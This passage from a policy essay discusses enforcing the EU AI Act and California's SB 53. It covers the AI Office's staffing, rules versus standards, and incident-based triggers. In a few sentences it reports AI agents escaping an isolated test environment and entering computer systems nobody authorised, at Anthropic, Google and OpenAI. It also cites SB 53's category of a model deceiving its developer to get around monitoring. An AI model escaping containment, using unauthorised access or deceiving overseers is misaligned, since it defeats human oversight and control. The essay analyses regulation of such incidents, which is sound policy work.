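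On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) quoted a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expect formal investigations to open in December or January.

Most of these questions are about what companies do. None of the published descriptions mentions a score for autonomy, unpredictability or opacity. The monitoring question, about whether developers can still follow what their own models are doing, comes closest to opacity.

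It is also uncertain whether the AI Act covers the incidents, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a *New York Times* article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that view, the Commission would have to decide how well the companies assessed the risk, and a model's test scores would be only part of the evidence.

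The AI Office has few people to do this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The *New York Times* later put the office's AI safety unit at about 40. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. It also cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and others object that the most demanding duties still depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify computing use and evaluation results.

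### Whether numbers should replace the words

Lawyers call a fixed legal test a rule and an open one a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when their content is decided. Legislators decide the content of a rule before people act, as with a speed limit of 55 miles per hour. Under a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, a judge decides afterwards what speed was unreasonable on that road.

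The argument for replacing words such as "autonomous" with numbers is:

1. Companies should be able to find out whether a duty applies before they act.
2. The words don't tell them, because reasonable people disagree about what they cover.
3. A number would tell them, and would treat similar companies alike.
4. A small authority can check a number more easily than it can argue about a word.
5. Some number follows the legal concern closely enough.
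6. Legislators can revise the number before it goes out of date.

Companies need notice of when a legal trigger applies to them, and the current wording can leave them without it. The European Commission says that a model's level of autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" when the Commission designates an individual model as having systemic risk, but the AI Act provides no unit for measuring autonomy.

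A numerical threshold gives companies notice of their legal duties only if they can calculate in time whether they meet it. They can calculate training compute in advance, but they can measure a benchmark score only once the model exists. A rule based on scores also treats companies alike only if they all test with the same tools and effort. Otherwise, a developer that works hard to find its model's abilities reports a higher score than a careless competitor with an identical model, and takes on more duties as a result. To prevent this, the authority would have to repeat the tests itself, which takes much more work than checking a number on a form.

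The fifth premise is the weakest. No single number measures all four senses of autonomy, and how opaque a model is depends on who is asking. Revision is also difficult, as the slow debate over the compute threshold shows.

Kaplow's economic analysis helps to show where numbers are worth the trouble. Rules usually cost more to write, and standards cost more to apply to each case. A rule becomes cheaper when the number of cases exceeds:

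(cost of writing the rule − cost of writing the standard) / (cost per case under the standard − cost per case under the rule)

Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs €1 million to write and €1,000 per case to apply, while a standard costs €100,000 to write and €20,000 per case to apply. The rule costs €900,000 more to write but saves €19,000 per case, so it becomes cheaper after about 47 cases. If the rule goes out of date every year, it needs more than 47 cases a year to be worthwhile.

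Few companies train frontier models, so a standard may be cheaper for deciding which models need extra supervision. Agents delete files and send payments constantly, so simple rules for those actions are worth writing, such as requiring a person's approval for payments above a set limit. However, the formula leaves out the harm from wrong decisions, which would far outweigh the savings on paperwork if a vague standard let one catastrophic model through.

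A standard also lets a judge examine the system that caused the harm, with the tools and permissions it had at the time. Because a standard sets no threshold score, a developer can't adjust its product to fall just below one. Kaplow also observes that court decisions can guide later cases, so a standard can gradually become more like a rule. But that requires decided cases, and few AI liability cases have reached the courts. Until more do, companies have to guess what care the law requires, and injured people have to pay experts to argue about it.

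### Numbers that start a review, and incidents that start a duty

A number can also trigger a review without deciding its outcome, as the AI Act's compute threshold does when a provider contests it. The number can then be fairly crude, because an error leads to a review rather than a wrong final decision. But reviews take staff time. If each one occupied two people for two weeks, the evaluation unit's 36 staff could complete about 450 a year if they did nothing else. That would be more than enough for the lowest projection of how many models would exceed the compute threshold by August 2026 (25), but not for the highest (about 2,000).

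Legislators can also use events as triggers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it uses a number for its scope. It then requires them to report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

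- Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The statute defines such a risk by the possibility of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

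A death or the theft of model weights is much easier to establish than a level of autonomy. The fourth kind of event requires no injury, but it again depends on vague words, since people can disagree about what is deceptive and how much the risk has increased.

The July breach of Hugging Face was one of the most serious AI incidents of the year, but SB 53 might not have required a report. As far as anyone has reported, the breach injured nobody, so the provision on loss of control wouldn't apply. The fourth provision might apply, but only if escaping an isolated test environment counts as deceiving the developer and the breach showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly dispute both points.

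Legislators could close this gap with a trigger for near misses, such as an agent entering a computer system that nobody had authorised it to use. Unauthorised entry can often be established from logs without measuring autonomy, and this trigger would have covered the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI incidents even though nobody was hurt. Developers would also need a duty to look for near misses, because they can't report events they haven't noticed. Anthropic found its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search.
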